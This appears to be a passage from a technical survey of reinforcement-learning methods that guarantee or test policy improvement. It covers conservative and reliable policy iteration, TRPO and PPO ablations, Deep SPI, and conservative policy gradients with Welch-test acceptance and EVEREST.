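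Cartpole is a pole-balancing task with two actions and a maximum undiscounted return of 500. Over 50 seeds, the conservative agent settled at an average return of about 480 with a standard deviation of about 20, while the deep Q-network averaged roughly 300 with a standard deviation of roughly 200. The conservative agent's small standard deviation is evidence of stability as well as reproducibility, because it would have risen to almost 70 if just one of the 50 runs had dropped to zero while the rest stayed near the top. A constant rate of 0.001 was also very stable but slow, and larger constant rates were faster but less stable. The adaptive rate achieved most of the stability and most of the speed.

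The comparison somewhat favors the method, because Vieillard and colleagues deliberately kept deep Q-network settings that were poor for Cartpole. They suspect that better tuning would have reduced the network's instability.

On Atari, the conservative agent beat a well-tuned baseline on 15 of 20 games, with five seeds per game, and more than doubled its score on some. But the method didn't stabilise learning as it had on Cartpole. To save computing time, Vieillard and colleagues chose the second formula with $\alpha_0 = 1$, an aggressive setting. They also let the agent act greedily on the critic's estimates instead of following its conservative policy, because this scored better. The Atari results are evidence that a mild form of the method can raise scores, but they don't show whether a cautious form would prevent collapses in large tasks.

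### Do these methods work because of the bound?

If TRPO and PPO step far outside the region where the theory applies, something else may explain their success. Engstrom and colleagues make the best-documented case for this. They found nine additions in a standard PPO implementation that the original paper barely mentions or leaves out, such as rescaling the rewards, normalising the observations and gradually lowering the learning rate. They then trained both algorithms with and without such additions. The table gives the average undiscounted returns, each taken over at least 80 agents.

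| Algorithm | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the additions | 2,513 | 3,292 | 806 |
| TRPO with the additions | 2,466 | 3,050 | 1,030 |
| PPO with additions but no clipping | 2,371 | 2,867 | 831 |
| PPO without the additions | 2,142 | 2,735 | 674 |
| TRPO without the additions | 2,043 | 2,791 | 586 |

On Hopper, the additions raised PPO's return by 17% and TRPO's by 21%, while switching between the two algorithms made little difference. Most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore came from the additions. PPO without clipping also beat PPO without the additions on all three tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a much larger study, with 250,000 agents, in which such details also accounted for most of the variation in performance.

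Clipping, or something changed along with it, helped PPO on Walker2d, where the 95% confidence intervals are 2,701 to 3,024 without clipping and 3,157 to 3,426 with it. The survey's description of PPO without clipping as indistinguishable from the full algorithm is therefore too strong for Walker2d, though it is fair for Humanoid.

Schulman and colleagues' test of PPO seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues. Schulman's group ran each version three times on seven MuJoCo tasks and scaled undiscounted returns so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the policy change. The average was negative because the unlimited version did much worse than a random policy on HalfCheetah. Versions with a fixed or adaptive penalty on the KL divergence scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

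The learning rates probably explain much of the difference. Schulman and colleagues kept the other settings fixed when they removed clipping, while Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings. The best policy learning rates they found without clipping were between about an eighth and a fifth of those with it. Clipping therefore isn't essential, but the experiment doesn't show that large policy changes are harmless, because a lower learning rate also keeps updates small and may have taken the place of clipping. Engstrom and colleagues also found that well-tuned TRPO and PPO both limited the average KL divergence, with or without PPO's additions.

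Defenders of the bound can therefore say that it identifies the right quantity to limit, even if it is useless for setting the limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* takes roughly this position, noting that trust region steps usually improve the policy despite the approximations. Two 2026 papers, *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, still start from TRPO's bound to derive methods for training language models, and the second again replaces the worst case with an average over the batch.

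This defence is reasonable but limited. The experiments support limiting the policy change in some way and tuning the limit by trial and error. PPO scored lower with clipping at 0.1 than at 0.2, although the theory would favour the smaller value. The experiments don't support the claim that a guarantee of steady improvement carries over to TRPO or PPO. PPO's collapse in Sandhu and Parr's four-room grid world is a direct counterexample. Their remedy is to gather data closer to what the next policy will visit instead of shrinking the step.

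The bounds give no useful guidance for DDPG and TD3, because both use deterministic actors. If the old policy applies a torque of 0.500 in some state and the new one applies 0.501, the two never choose the same action there. Their total variation distance in that state is therefore 1, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite, even though the robot would move almost the same way. The slow target actor is not a conservative update in Kakade and Langford's sense either, because it averages network weights instead of action probabilities.

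The deep methods have also stopped checking each candidate policy with fresh episodes, which protected the original algorithm from a bad critic. According to Eshwar and colleagues, as of 2025 neither conservative nor safe policy iteration had a version for approximate value functions that kept the guarantee of improvement at every step. A replacement for the check has to either include the critic's error in the bound or compare the returns of the two policies directly, as an acceptance test does.

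## Guarantees that allow for an inaccurate critic

Limiting the size of a policy change doesn't help if an inaccurate critic moves the policy in the wrong direction. TRPO's bound excludes this case by assuming exact advantages.

More recent theory often makes a weaker assumption about the critic. *Curvature-Equilibrated Policy Optimization for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the critic's error stays below a fixed limit for every state and action. *CARE-VI* (2026) allows a limited bias plus random errors that are rarely large. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) subtracts the errors from the guaranteed gain instead of assuming that they are small. If the critic's estimate of each policy's value can be off by $\epsilon$, it may be too high for the new policy and too low for the old one, so the guaranteed gain shrinks by $2\epsilon$. Using such a bound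 requires knowing $\epsilon$, which is unknown in deep reinforcement learning.

Three other approaches change the algorithm. Eshwar and colleagues constrain the critic so that any error is an underestimate. Sandhu and Parr collect data in the states where the critic's errors matter most. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, learn an environment model, whose prediction errors are easier to measure than a critic's.

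### Reliable policy iteration

Reliable policy iteration (RPI) improves the policy greedily, as ordinary policy iteration does, but evaluates it differently. For any table of estimates $f$, let

$$(T^\pi f)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma f(s',\pi(s'))\,\big]$$

be the Bellman target under policy $\pi$. From all the functions that the critic can represent, RPI picks the $f_{k+1}$ that lies farthest from the previous estimate $f_k$ and satisfies

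$$T^{\pi_k} f_{k+1} \;\ge\; f_{k+1} \;\ge\; f_k$$

in every state and for every action.

The first inequality keeps the estimates at or below the true values. Raising an estimate can never lower a target, so applying $T^\pi$ to both sides of $T^\pi f \ge f$ preserves the inequality. Repeating this gives

$$f \le T^\pi f \le T^\pi T^\pi f \le \dots \to Q^\pi .$$

The second inequality prevents the estimates from falling. The next iteration also has at least one valid choice, $f_{k+1}$ itself, because the new policy $\pi_{k+1}$ takes the actions that $f_{k+1}$ rates highest, so $T^{\pi_{k+1}} f_{k+1} \ge T^{\pi_k} f_{k+1} \ge f_{k+1}$. RPI must start from an $f_0$ that satisfies the first inequality, such as $f_0 = 0$ if rewards are never negative.

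The guarantees hold however crude the critic is, and RPI reduces to ordinary policy iteration when the critic is a full table. The other assumptions are more demanding, since the theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, and the algorithm must know the transition probabilities and solve the constrained problem exactly.

RPI guarantees that a lower bound on performance rises, but performance itself can still drop. For example, a policy with a value of 80 and a lower bound of 30 may be followed by one with a value of 50 and a lower bound of 40. This satisfies the theorem even though the value fell by 30.

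A small example from Eshwar and colleagues shows a benefit and a drawback of RPI. In either of two starting states, the agent can stay, for a reward of −1 per step, or jump, for −2 and then −10 per step forever. At $\gamma = 0.9$, staying is worth −10 and jumping −92. The critic has one adjustable number $p$ and estimates the value of staying as $p$ and of jumping as $2p + 15$. An agent that always stays has data only on staying, so an ordinary fit gives $p = -10$. This is correct for staying but puts the value of jumping at −5, so the greedy policy jumps. RPI starts from $p = -57.5$, where staying has the higher estimate, and no other value of $p$ satisfies both inequalities. RPI therefore keeps the policy of staying, but its lower bound on that policy's value remains −57.5, far below the true value of −10.

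### The conservative variant

Conservative RPI (CRPI) uses the same critic but mixes the greedy policy into the old one at a rate $\alpha$, as Kakade and Langford did. Let $\hat J$ be the floor averaged over the starting states and actions, and $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ the greedy policy's average advantage according to the critic. Then, leaving out a term that can only help,

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) \;\ge\; \hat J + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\alpha\,\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \frac{\alpha^2\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}\,D\,S\right).$$

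$D$ is the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, which is at most 2, and $S$ is the range of the estimated advantages. This bound uses the critic's estimates where the original used the true values, so anyone who knows the transition probabilities can calculate it.

Of the two variants, only CRPI has a bound on improvement per step, but that bound is measured from the floor on the old policy's value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\hat{\mathbb{A}} = 0.1$, $S = 1$ and $D = 2$, the best rate is about 0.0005 and the guaranteed margin about 0.0025. If the old policy is worth 80 and its floor is 30, the new one is guaranteed to be worth at least 30.0025. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee relative to the old policy's true value would be preferable, but that value is known only approximately.

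CRPI's shortfall from the optimum also provably shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ iterations, down to a level that depends on the critic's error. The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting the states and actions that the optimal policy visits. If each of these makes up at least 1% of the agent's visits, rewards are at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 10 only after about 32 billion iterations, even with a practically exact critic.

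Both variants did much better on small problems than one would expect from such numbers. In one, an inventory problem with 50 stock levels and 50 possible orders, the critic had only 75 random features for 2,500 combinations. RPI had the best average result over 100 seeds. Conservative policy iteration and a later refinement of it estimated the returns more accurately but found worse policies, which supports the idea that avoiding overestimates can matter more than accuracy. CRPI was competitive but varied more between runs than RPI, so the conservative update didn't improve reproducibility there.

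### What the deep version of RPI gives up

For continuous control, Eshwar and colleagues changed the critic's loss in DDPG to

$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\big(Q_\phi(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)^2 + \lambda \max\big(0,\; Q_\phi(s_i,a_i) - y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The extra term penalises the critic whenever its estimate exceeds the target.

This gives up both guarantees. The loss omits the constraint $f_{k+1} \ge f_k$, so the estimates can fall. The other inequality becomes a penalty with a single weight $\lambda$ for all states and actions. Every 10,000 steps the algorithm doubles $\lambda$ if fewer than 75% of recent samples satisfied the inequality, and otherwise halves it, so it allows violations in up to a quarter of the samples. The target also comes from a learned network. The result is a version of DDPG that is biased towards underestimation,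 much as TD3 is because it takes the minimum of two critics.

The table gives the final returns over five seeds, with standard deviations.

| Task | DDPG | DDPG with the RPI penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 257.6 ± 9.7 | 270.9 ± 2.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 564.8 ± 64.7 | 632.0 ± 50.4 |
| Walker2d | 200.3 ± 34.1 | 319.9 ± 17.1 |
| Ant | 182.8 ± 7.6 | 208.2 ± 73.5 |

These scores look very low next to TD3's undiscounted return of 4,683 on Walker2d. The paper doesn't specify whether they are discounted, but they probably are, because Eshwar and colleagues plot them on the same scale as the critic's estimates. If so, a score of 320 corresponds to an undiscounted return of about 3,200 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

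The improvement on Walker2d is large compared with the spread between runs. On Ant it is smaller than the spread, and the runs with the penalty varied far more than the runs without it. The critic's estimates mostly stayed below the measured returns, as intended. But Eshwar and colleagues compared the method only with DDPG, so the results don't show whether it adds anything to TD3's remedy for overestimation. They didn't test a deep version of CRPI.

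### Sampling the next policy's states

Sandhu and Parr's method, *approximate next policy sampling*, shifts the critic's training data towards the states that the new policy will visit, without changing the critic's loss.

It does so with two policies. The critic learns the values of the target policy $\pi$, while a *behaviour policy* $\beta$ controls the agent and gathers the data. Each round has four steps:

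1. Run $\beta$ to collect a batch of data.
2. Train the critic on the values of $\pi$, reweighting the data to correct for the difference between $\beta$ and $\pi$.
3. Update $\beta$ towards actions that the critic rates highly.
4. If the critic's estimates have settled, replace $\pi$ with $\beta$. Otherwise keep $\pi$ as it is.

The estimates count as settled when their average change, relative to the size of the returns, stays below a threshold for several rounds. If this takes too long, the algorithm switches anyway.

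The guarantee concerns the moment of the switch. Suppose the last update changed the behaviour policy's action probabilities by a total variation distance of at most $\delta(1-\gamma)$ in every state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the critic's average error on data from the behaviour policy just before that update, and $\mathbb{A}$ the new target policy's estimated average advantage over the old one. Then

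$$v^{\pi_{\text{new}}}(s_0) - v^{\pi}(s_0) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \varepsilon - \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

The condition on the last update ensures that the shares of time spent in each state and action shift by at most $\delta$. The theorem also assumes that no single critic error exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the average error on the new policy's states is at most $\varepsilon + 2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. The performance difference lemma then gives the result.

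The target policy may change by any amount, so its advantage $\mathbb{A}$ can accumulate over many behaviour updates and become large, whereas conservative policy iteration multiplies the advantage by a small $\alpha$.

However, the required stability is extreme. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can gain more than 100, so $\mathbb{A}$ can't exceed 1 if the critic is accurate. For the term $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to be below 1, $\delta$ must be below 0.005, which limits the last behaviour update to a change of 0.00005 in any state. This is 50 times stricter than the limit of 0.0025 for conservative policy iteration, where the penalty falls with the square of the step. PPO's steps are much larger than either limit.

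The four-room grid world illustrates the mechanism. The agent starts in the top left room and the goal is in the bottom right one. The first target policy moves at random and rarely gets near the goal, so its own data would be of little use for estimating values there. Sandhu and Parr's version of PPO kept this target policy until round 30, while the behaviour policy moved on and gathered data around the goal. Over 195 rounds, the algorithm replaced the target policy 40 times and found the optimal route. Standard PPO recovered from its collapse only by learning to go through the top rooms every time, even when a random move had pushed the agent towards the bottom ones.

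Sandhu and Parr then compared their method with PPO on 16 Atari games, with five seeds each, and on 12 continuous-control tasks in the Brax physics simulator, with 12 seeds each. One variant of their method switches when the estimates settle, and the other on a fixed schedule. All figures in the table are relative to PPO, and the last two columns measure policy changes by KL divergence at the switch.

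| Tasks and switching rule | Median score | Tasks where it beat PPO | Target policy change | Behaviour policy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, when settled | 105.0% | 69% | 1.96 times | 0.70 times |
| Atari, every 9 rounds | 104.0% | 56% | 6.11 times | 0.94 times |
| Brax, when settled | 100.2% | 50% | 1.08 times | 1.05 times |
| Brax, every 8 rounds | 97.4% | 42% | 14.89 times | 1.40 times |

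On Atari, the variant that waits for the estimates to settle was significantly better than PPO on six games and significantly worse on none. The 10% significance level is lenient, but chance alone would produce only one or two significant differences, in either direction, in 16 comparisons. The fixed schedule did about as well by the median and better by the mean, so the results are stronger evidence for slower target updates than for this test of when to switch.

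The Brax results are weaker. The variant with the settling rule replaced its target policy in about 97% of rounds, so it was almost the same as PPO and barely tested the idea. The fixed schedule made large jumps, but it scored only 84% as high as PPO on Hopper and 73% as high on Walker2d. Sandhu and Parr suspect that the corrections for off-policy data become too noisy when the policy draws its torques from a normal distribution.

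The Atari results challenge the view that the target policy must change in small steps. But Sandhu and Parr concede that the behaviour policy still has to, and they use PPO's clipping to restrain it. This matters for anyone worried about collapses, because the behaviour policy controls the robot. The theorem compares one target policy with the next and does not guard against a bad behaviour policy between switches.

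### Deep SPI

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is an older line of work on changing a policy without making it substantially worse, mostly for tabular problems with a fixed dataset. Delgrange and colleagues extend it to agents that learn as they act and that also train a *world model*, a network that predicts rewards and next states. They limit the ratio of new to old action probabilities:

$$2 - C \;\le\; \frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} \;\le\; C, \qquad 1 < C < 2 .$$

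Their first theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, exact advantages, data that covers every state, and an initial policy that gives every action some probability. If each update maximises the average advantage within the ratio limit, the values never fall and they converge to the optimum.

Steady improvement follows almost directly from these assumptions. The limit applies to each state separately, and changing nothing in a state gives an average advantage of exactly zero, so the best permitted change gives at least zero. The policy iteration argument then applies, and $C$ doesn't have to be close to 1. Delgrange and colleagues point out that PPO has the same guarantee under the same assumptions. But PPO still collapsed in the four-room grid world, which has finitely many states and actions, so the guarantee is of little use when a neural critic estimates the advantages.

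A second result does allow for error, and it doesn't require finite states. It assumes that episodes end, that the model is smooth enough and that its internal representation of states stays fixed during the update. The gain in the real environment is then at least the gain in the world model minus

$$\zeta = H\,L\left(\frac{1}{1/D-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$H$ is the average episode length under the old policy, and $D$ is now the largest probability ratio. $L$ is a weighted sum of the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, measured on the old policy's data. So this bound depends on the model's error instead of the critic's.

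The bound holds only if $D$ is below $1/\gamma$. A sequence of $t$ actions can become up to $D^t$ times as likely under the new policy, while discounting multiplies its effect by $\gamma^t$, so the sum over $t$ may not be finite unless $D\gamma < 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $D$ must be below about 1.01, so an action with a probability of 0.5 can rise to at most about 0.505, whereas PPO's usual clipping range extends to 0.6.

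The model also has to be extremely accurate. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a largest ratio of 1.005, $\zeta$ is about 299,000 times $L$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, keeping $\zeta$ below 10 requires an $L$ below about 0.00003.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantages and puts the result into PPO's clipped objective, which discourages large ratios but doesn't enforce the ratio limit. The paper's claim that the algorithm retains the theoretical guarantees is too strong.

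A small maze shows how the model can help. The agent usually enters an upper corridor and occasionally a lower one. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns a reward of 1. Moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor but incurs a much larger penalty in the lower one. PPO's network learned nearly the same representation for both end cells, so the agent always moved right and got a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished the two cells, chose the correct action in each and got a return of about 8.

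On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than PPO and than a version of PPO that trained a world model without clipping the model's losses. It also predicted transitions more accurately than that version. Delgrange and colleagues also built DreamSPI, a variant that trains its policy entirely on trajectories generated by the world model. DreamSPI is the closest to what the second theorem describes, but its median score was below the baselines'. These results are therefore stronger evidence that the world model helps learning than that it makes updates safe.

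### What a practitioner could check

All three approaches have conditions that a practitioner can partly monitor during training.

| Method | What training data can show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable policy iteration | how often estimates exceed their targets, and whether they exceed measured returns | whether the inequality holds in every state and for every action |
| Approximate next policy sampling | how much the estimates still change, and how far the last update moved the behaviour policy | the critic's true error |
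| Deep SPI | the model's prediction errors, and the probability ratios for sampled actions | the largest ratio in any state, and whether the model is smooth enough |

RPI has the simplest check, which is to run the policy, add up the discounted rewards and compare the total with the critic's initial estimate. If the estimate is consistently higher, it is not a lower bound. A lower estimate is encouraging but doesn't prove that the bound holds in states the policy hasn't visited, which are the ones that matter when the policy changes.

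Estimates that have stopped changing are weaker evidence, because a critic can settle on wrong values. Sandhu and Parr acknowledge that the quantities in their theorem can't be measured, and they use the change in the estimates as a substitute. In the grid world, this change tracked the critic's error reasonably well.

Deep SPI depends on the kind of error that is easiest to measure, since every transition includes the true reward and next state. But at $\gamma = 0.99$ the check would almost always fail, because it would require extremely small errors and ratios.

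DDPG and TD3 have deterministic actors, so only the RPI penalty carries over to them directly. A practitioner can estimate the return of any fixed policy by running fresh episodes, without relying on a critic or a world model, but none of the three methods uses such estimates to decide whether to accept a new policy.

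## Conservative policy gradients: testing a policy before accepting it

Tessler and colleagues build such a comparison of returns into DDPG and TD3. Their method, *conservative policy gradients*, freezes the target policy and replaces it only when fresh episodes give good evidence that the online policy is better. TRPO and PPO limit how far one update can move the policy, whereas this method lets the online policy move any distance from the target policy, because replacement depends on measured returns.

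### The algorithm

In ordinary DDPG the target policy follows the online policy at every training step, even when the online policy is getting worse. The conservative version works as follows, in the notation used for DDPG above:

```
copy the starting weights:  θ⁻ ← θ,  φ⁻ ← φ
repeat for every training step:
    act in the simulator and store the transition
    draw a batch from the replay buffer
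    y ← r + γ Q_φ⁻(s', π_θ⁻(s'))
    move φ to reduce (Q_φ(s, a) − y)²
    move θ to increase Q_φ⁻(s, π_θ(s))
    φ⁻ ← τφ + (1 − τ)φ⁻
    after every N training steps:
        run π_θ and π_θ⁻ for K fresh episodes each
        if a one-sided Welch test gives p < δ:  θ⁻ ← θ
```

The last three lines replace the gradual averaging of the policy weights. A smaller difference from DDPG is that the actor follows the gradient of the slow copy of the critic instead of the latest one. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent acts at random and Polyak averaging still updates the target policy. Testing begins after that. Most of the experiments use the same scheme on top of TD3.

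If the online policy fails the test, the algorithm continues training it without resetting it, then tests it again N steps later.

The method protects only the target policy, so that is the policy to deploy. The online policy can still collapse between tests, which would matter on a real robot because that policy gathers the training data.

Tessler and colleagues describe the method as a cycle of evaluation and improvement, like policy iteration. The frozen target policy is $\pi_k$, the critic evaluates it, and the online policy searches for the greedy policy $\pi_{k+1}$. This parallel is loose in ordinary DDPG because the policy under evaluation changes at every step. Freezing it gives the critic a fixed policy to evaluate, and the Hopper experiments in the original TD3 paper suggest that this helps the critic's estimates settle.

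The test is a weaker substitute for the exact values that guarantee improvement in policy iteration. Policy iteration improves the value in every state and reaches an optimal policy. The test only compares average returns from the task's starting states, and a run that never finds a better candidate can stay at a mediocre policy forever. Tessler and colleagues therefore claim that their method is stable, but not that it converges.

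Another advantage of copying over averaging is that the accepted target policy is a network that has just been run for K episodes. Averaging two networks' weights produces a third network, which may behave unlike either of them when the networks are nonlinear.

### Why the target critic isn't frozen too

When Tessler and colleagues updated both target networks at the same time, performance got worse. They suspect that periodic critic updates add a third timescale to learning, and algorithms with three timescales are hard to tune.

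The Bellman equation suggests a more concrete reason. While the target critic is fixed, the online critic can at best learn

$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\phi^-}\big(s', \pi_{\theta^-}(s')\big),$$

which is one step of real reward followed by the old estimates. Even a perfect fit is therefore like a single sweep of value iteration, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it takes 69 of those to guarantee that the error halves. If the target critic were refreshed once every 10,000 steps, that would be 690,000 steps, most of a typical run. Polyak averaging feeds new estimates into the targets at every step, so the critic can work out the value of the frozen policy before the next test.

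### The test with ten episodes

The null hypothesis is that the online policy's expected return is no higher than the target policy's. From the K returns of each policy, the algorithm computes the means $\hat\mu$ and standard deviations $\hat\sigma$, and then

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu_{\text{online}} - \hat\mu_{\text{target}}}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_{\text{online}}^2/K + \hat\sigma_{\text{target}}^2/K}} .$$

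The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two means. Welch's t-test allows the two policies' returns to have different standard deviations, which is useful here because a policy that sometimes falls has much more variable returns than one that never does. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this large if the two expected returns were equal. The algorithm accepts the online policy when $p$ is below the error level $\delta$. The test uses undiscounted returns, although the critic learns discounted values.

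Suppose the online policy averages 3,400 over ten Hopper episodes with a standard deviation of 300, and the target policy averages 3,200 with a standard deviation of 200. Then

$$t = \frac{3{,}400 - 3{,}200}{\sqrt{300^2/10 + 200^2/10}} = \frac{200}{114} = 1.75,$$

and $p$ is about 0.05. At $\delta = 0.1$ the online policy replaces the target. If both standard deviations were 900, the standard error would be 402, $t$ would be 0.50 and $p$ about 0.31. The algorithm would then keep the old policy, although the measured gain is the same.

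Tessler and colleagues compute $p$ from the normal distribution, as $1 - \Phi(t)$. In the first example this gives 0.04, slightly less than the value from the t-distribution, so with ten episodes their test is a little more lenient than a standard Welch test. The distribution of the returns and the number of tests in a run also affect whether the stated confidence holds in practice.

The paper contains misprints that matter for implementing the method. The first version misstates the null hypothesis and has a wrong sign in the formula for $t$. The second version defines $p$ as $1 - \Phi(t)$ but accepts the new policy when $p > 1 - \delta$. Taken literally, that rule would reject the policy in the first example, since 0.04 is not above 0.9, and would accept one whose mean was 200 lower. The pseudocode in the first version shows the intended rule, which is to switch only when improvement is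 likely.

### Choosing the interval, the number of episodes and the error level

The user sets the number of training steps between tests (N), the number of episodes per policy (K), and the error level (δ). K and δ determine how large a gain must be to pass the test. The table gives the smallest measured gain in mean return that passes when both policies' returns have a standard deviation of 900. The last column gives the number of steps one test takes if every episode lasts 1,000 steps.

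| Episodes per policy | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 | Simulator steps per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 510 | 800 | 1,060 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 350 | 540 | 700 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 110 | 160 | 210 | 200,000 |

Tessler and colleagues tried these values on Hopper, along with δ = 0.5, at which any gain passes. Five episodes with δ = 0.05 is a poor combination because the required gain of 1,060 is almost a third of a good Hopper policy's return. With 100 episodes the test can detect much smaller gains, but five tests would take a million simulator steps.

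The online policy keeps training after a refusal, so small improvements over several intervals can add up to the required gain. The threshold also falls as the policies become more consistent. With standard deviations of 300 and 200, as in the first example, ten episodes and δ = 0.1 require a gain of only about 150.

A cautious test rejects many real improvements. If the online policy is truly better by 200 and both standard deviations are 900, a test with ten episodes and δ = 0.1 will detect the improvement only about one time in five.

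Frequent tests let the agent adopt an improvement sooner. Tessler and colleagues argue that the online policy may find the greedy policy for a given target rather quickly, after which further training against that target gains little. But each test takes simulator time and is another chance to accept a policy wrongly.

The first version uses δ = 0.1, ten episodes and a test every 1,000 steps. The second recommends δ between 0.1 and 0.2, again with ten episodes. It tests every 10,000 steps on Hopper and the two pendulum tasks, and every 50,000 steps on Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah.

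The second version also counts test episodes towards each run's budget of a million interactions. If episodes run to full length, testing every 10,000 steps uses about two thirds of the interactions, and testing every 50,000 steps uses 29%. Testing every 1,000 steps, as in the first version, would use 95% and leave fewer than 50,000 steps for training. Poor policies take fewer interactions to test on tasks where a fall ends the episode.

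Tessler and colleagues always run both policies for the same number of episodes. As an extension, they suggest using the means and variances so far to choose which policy to run next, so that the episodes are run where they are most informative.

### When the online policy gets stuck

Freezing the target policy often caused the online policy to settle on a poor solution, after which it failed every test and the run stopped improving. The critic estimates the target policy's values, and its errors grow as the online policy moves away from the target.

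The first version of the paper adds two devices against this:

- **A distance penalty.** The actor's loss includes a term for the difference between the actions of the online and target policies. This resembles the limits in TRPO and PPO, but it measures the distance between the actions themselves, so it also works for deterministic actors.
- **Noise in the weights.** If the target policy hasn't changed for more than 20,000 steps, the algorithm adds random noise to the weights of the online policy, in the hope of moving it out of a local optimum.

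The noise can't harm the target policy, which stays in place until another policy beats it, but the stated scale of the noise looks too large. Each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 1, while the weights of a typical actor network are much smaller. The noise would overwhelm what the network had learned and push nearly every torque to its limit, a condition in which Bjorck and colleagues' agents often failed to learn. A smaller scale would be safer for anyone who copies the idea.

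Tessler and colleagues report that the noise helps but doesn't always prevent a run from stalling. The distance penalty in the first version also limits the size of the policy change, so that version isn't a pure test of acceptance by returns.

### Keeping the higher mean

To find out whether the statistical test is needed, Tessler and colleagues compare it with two simpler rules. Both keep the policy with the higher mean return and ignore the variance.

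*Max with re-evaluation* runs both policies for K fresh episodes at every test and copies the online policy if its mean is higher. This is the same as the Welch test with δ = 0.5, because $p$ is below 0.5 exactly when the online policy has the higher mean.

*Max without re-evaluation* runs only the online policy and compares its mean with the score that the target policy achieved when it was accepted. This halves the number of episodes needed for a test, but the stored score is biased upwards, like the best score among many saved policies. Suppose ten policies all have a true average return of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 900. Each ten-episode mean has a standard error of 285, so the highest of the ten means will be about 3,440 on average. A new policy with a true average of 3,300 would probably score below that and be rejected, even though it is better than all ten.

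The three rules differ widely in how often they switch between equally good policies. The Welch test at δ = 0.1 switches in about 10% of cases, and max with re-evaluation switches in half of them. Max without re-evaluation switches only when a policy sets a new record. If all the policies are equally good, the $k$-th policy tested does so with probability $1/k$, so the chance of a switch falls to 10% at the tenth policy and about 3% at the thirtieth. Tessler and colleagues expected the bias to increase the variance of the results, but it may also reduce it, because the rule gets more conservative as the run goes on.

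TD7, a successor to TD3 introduced in *For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023), uses a similar device, but only to choose the final policy. It holds each policy fixed for several training episodes and, at test time, uses the one that performed best. The assessment needs little extra data because the same episodes are also used for training. But TD7 updates its target networks on a fixed schedule, whatever the returns, so a bad policy can still become the one the critic evaluates.

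### EVEREST and the outside benchmark

Tessler, Merlis and Mannor later extended the method with two co-authors and renamed it EVEREST, from "never worse, mostly better". Khanna, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2023), in *Never Worse, Mostly Better*, distinguish two kinds of stability. Let $J^{\pi_k}$ be the expected return of the policy in episode $k$. An algorithm is *δ-internally stable* if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

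$$J^{\pi_k} \ge J^{\pi_{k-1}} \quad\text{for every episode } k,$$

and *δ-externally stable* with respect to a benchmark policy $\pi_{\text{ext}}$ if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J^{\pi_k} \ge J^{\pi_{\text{ext}}} \quad\text{for every episode } k.$$

The benchmark could be a human operator, a hand-written controller or an agent from an earlier training run. If the benchmark's return is 2,500, an agent that climbs steadily from 0 to 2,000 is internally but not externally stable, and one that falls from 3,500 to 2,600 is externally but not internally stable. In both definitions, δ is the permitted probability of even one violation during the run, which is much stricter than an error level of δ for each test.

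EVEREST keeps the acceptance test for internal stability. External stability needs a different method, because a new agent will at first perform worse than any decent benchmark but must act to learn. EVEREST therefore lets the benchmark take control where the agent isn't yet good enough.

The justification is a theorem about combining policies. Given policies $\pi^{(1)}, \dots, \pi^{(M)}$, let $\pi$ follow, in each state, whichever of them has the highest value there. Then

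$$v^{\pi}(s) \ge \max_i v^{\pi^{(i)}}(s) \quad\text{in every state } s.$$

For example, one Hopper policy might be fast but unable to recover from a stumble, and another slow but good at recovering. If the first has a value of 300 when the robot is upright and 20 when it stumbles, and the second has values of 150 and 100, then the combined policy has a value of at least 300 when upright and 100 in a stumble. It may well do better, because the fast policy takes over again once the slow one has restored the robot's balance.

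The proof resembles the one for policy iteration. Write $m(s)$ for the highest of the individual values in state $s$, and let $j$ be the policy that attains it. Then

$$m(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, v^{\pi^{(j)}}(s')\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, m(s')\big],$$

since $m(s')$ is at least as high as any individual value in the next state. Applying the same step to $m(s')$, and so on, replaces every estimate with the rewards that the combined policy earns, and the right-hand side approaches $v^\pi(s)$.

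The theorem assumes that the values are known. If each value can be off by $\epsilon$, the total loss can reach $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, much as in approximate policy iteration. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.1 could lead to a loss of up to 20.

Khanna and colleagues apply the idea to two policies, the learner and the benchmark. In each state, EVEREST restricts the learner to an *admissible set* of actions that are, with high probability, at least as good as following the benchmark. This should work because of the performance difference lemma. If no action has a negative advantage over the benchmark, the discounted sum of the advantages can't be negative, so the agent's expected discounted return is at least the benchmark's.

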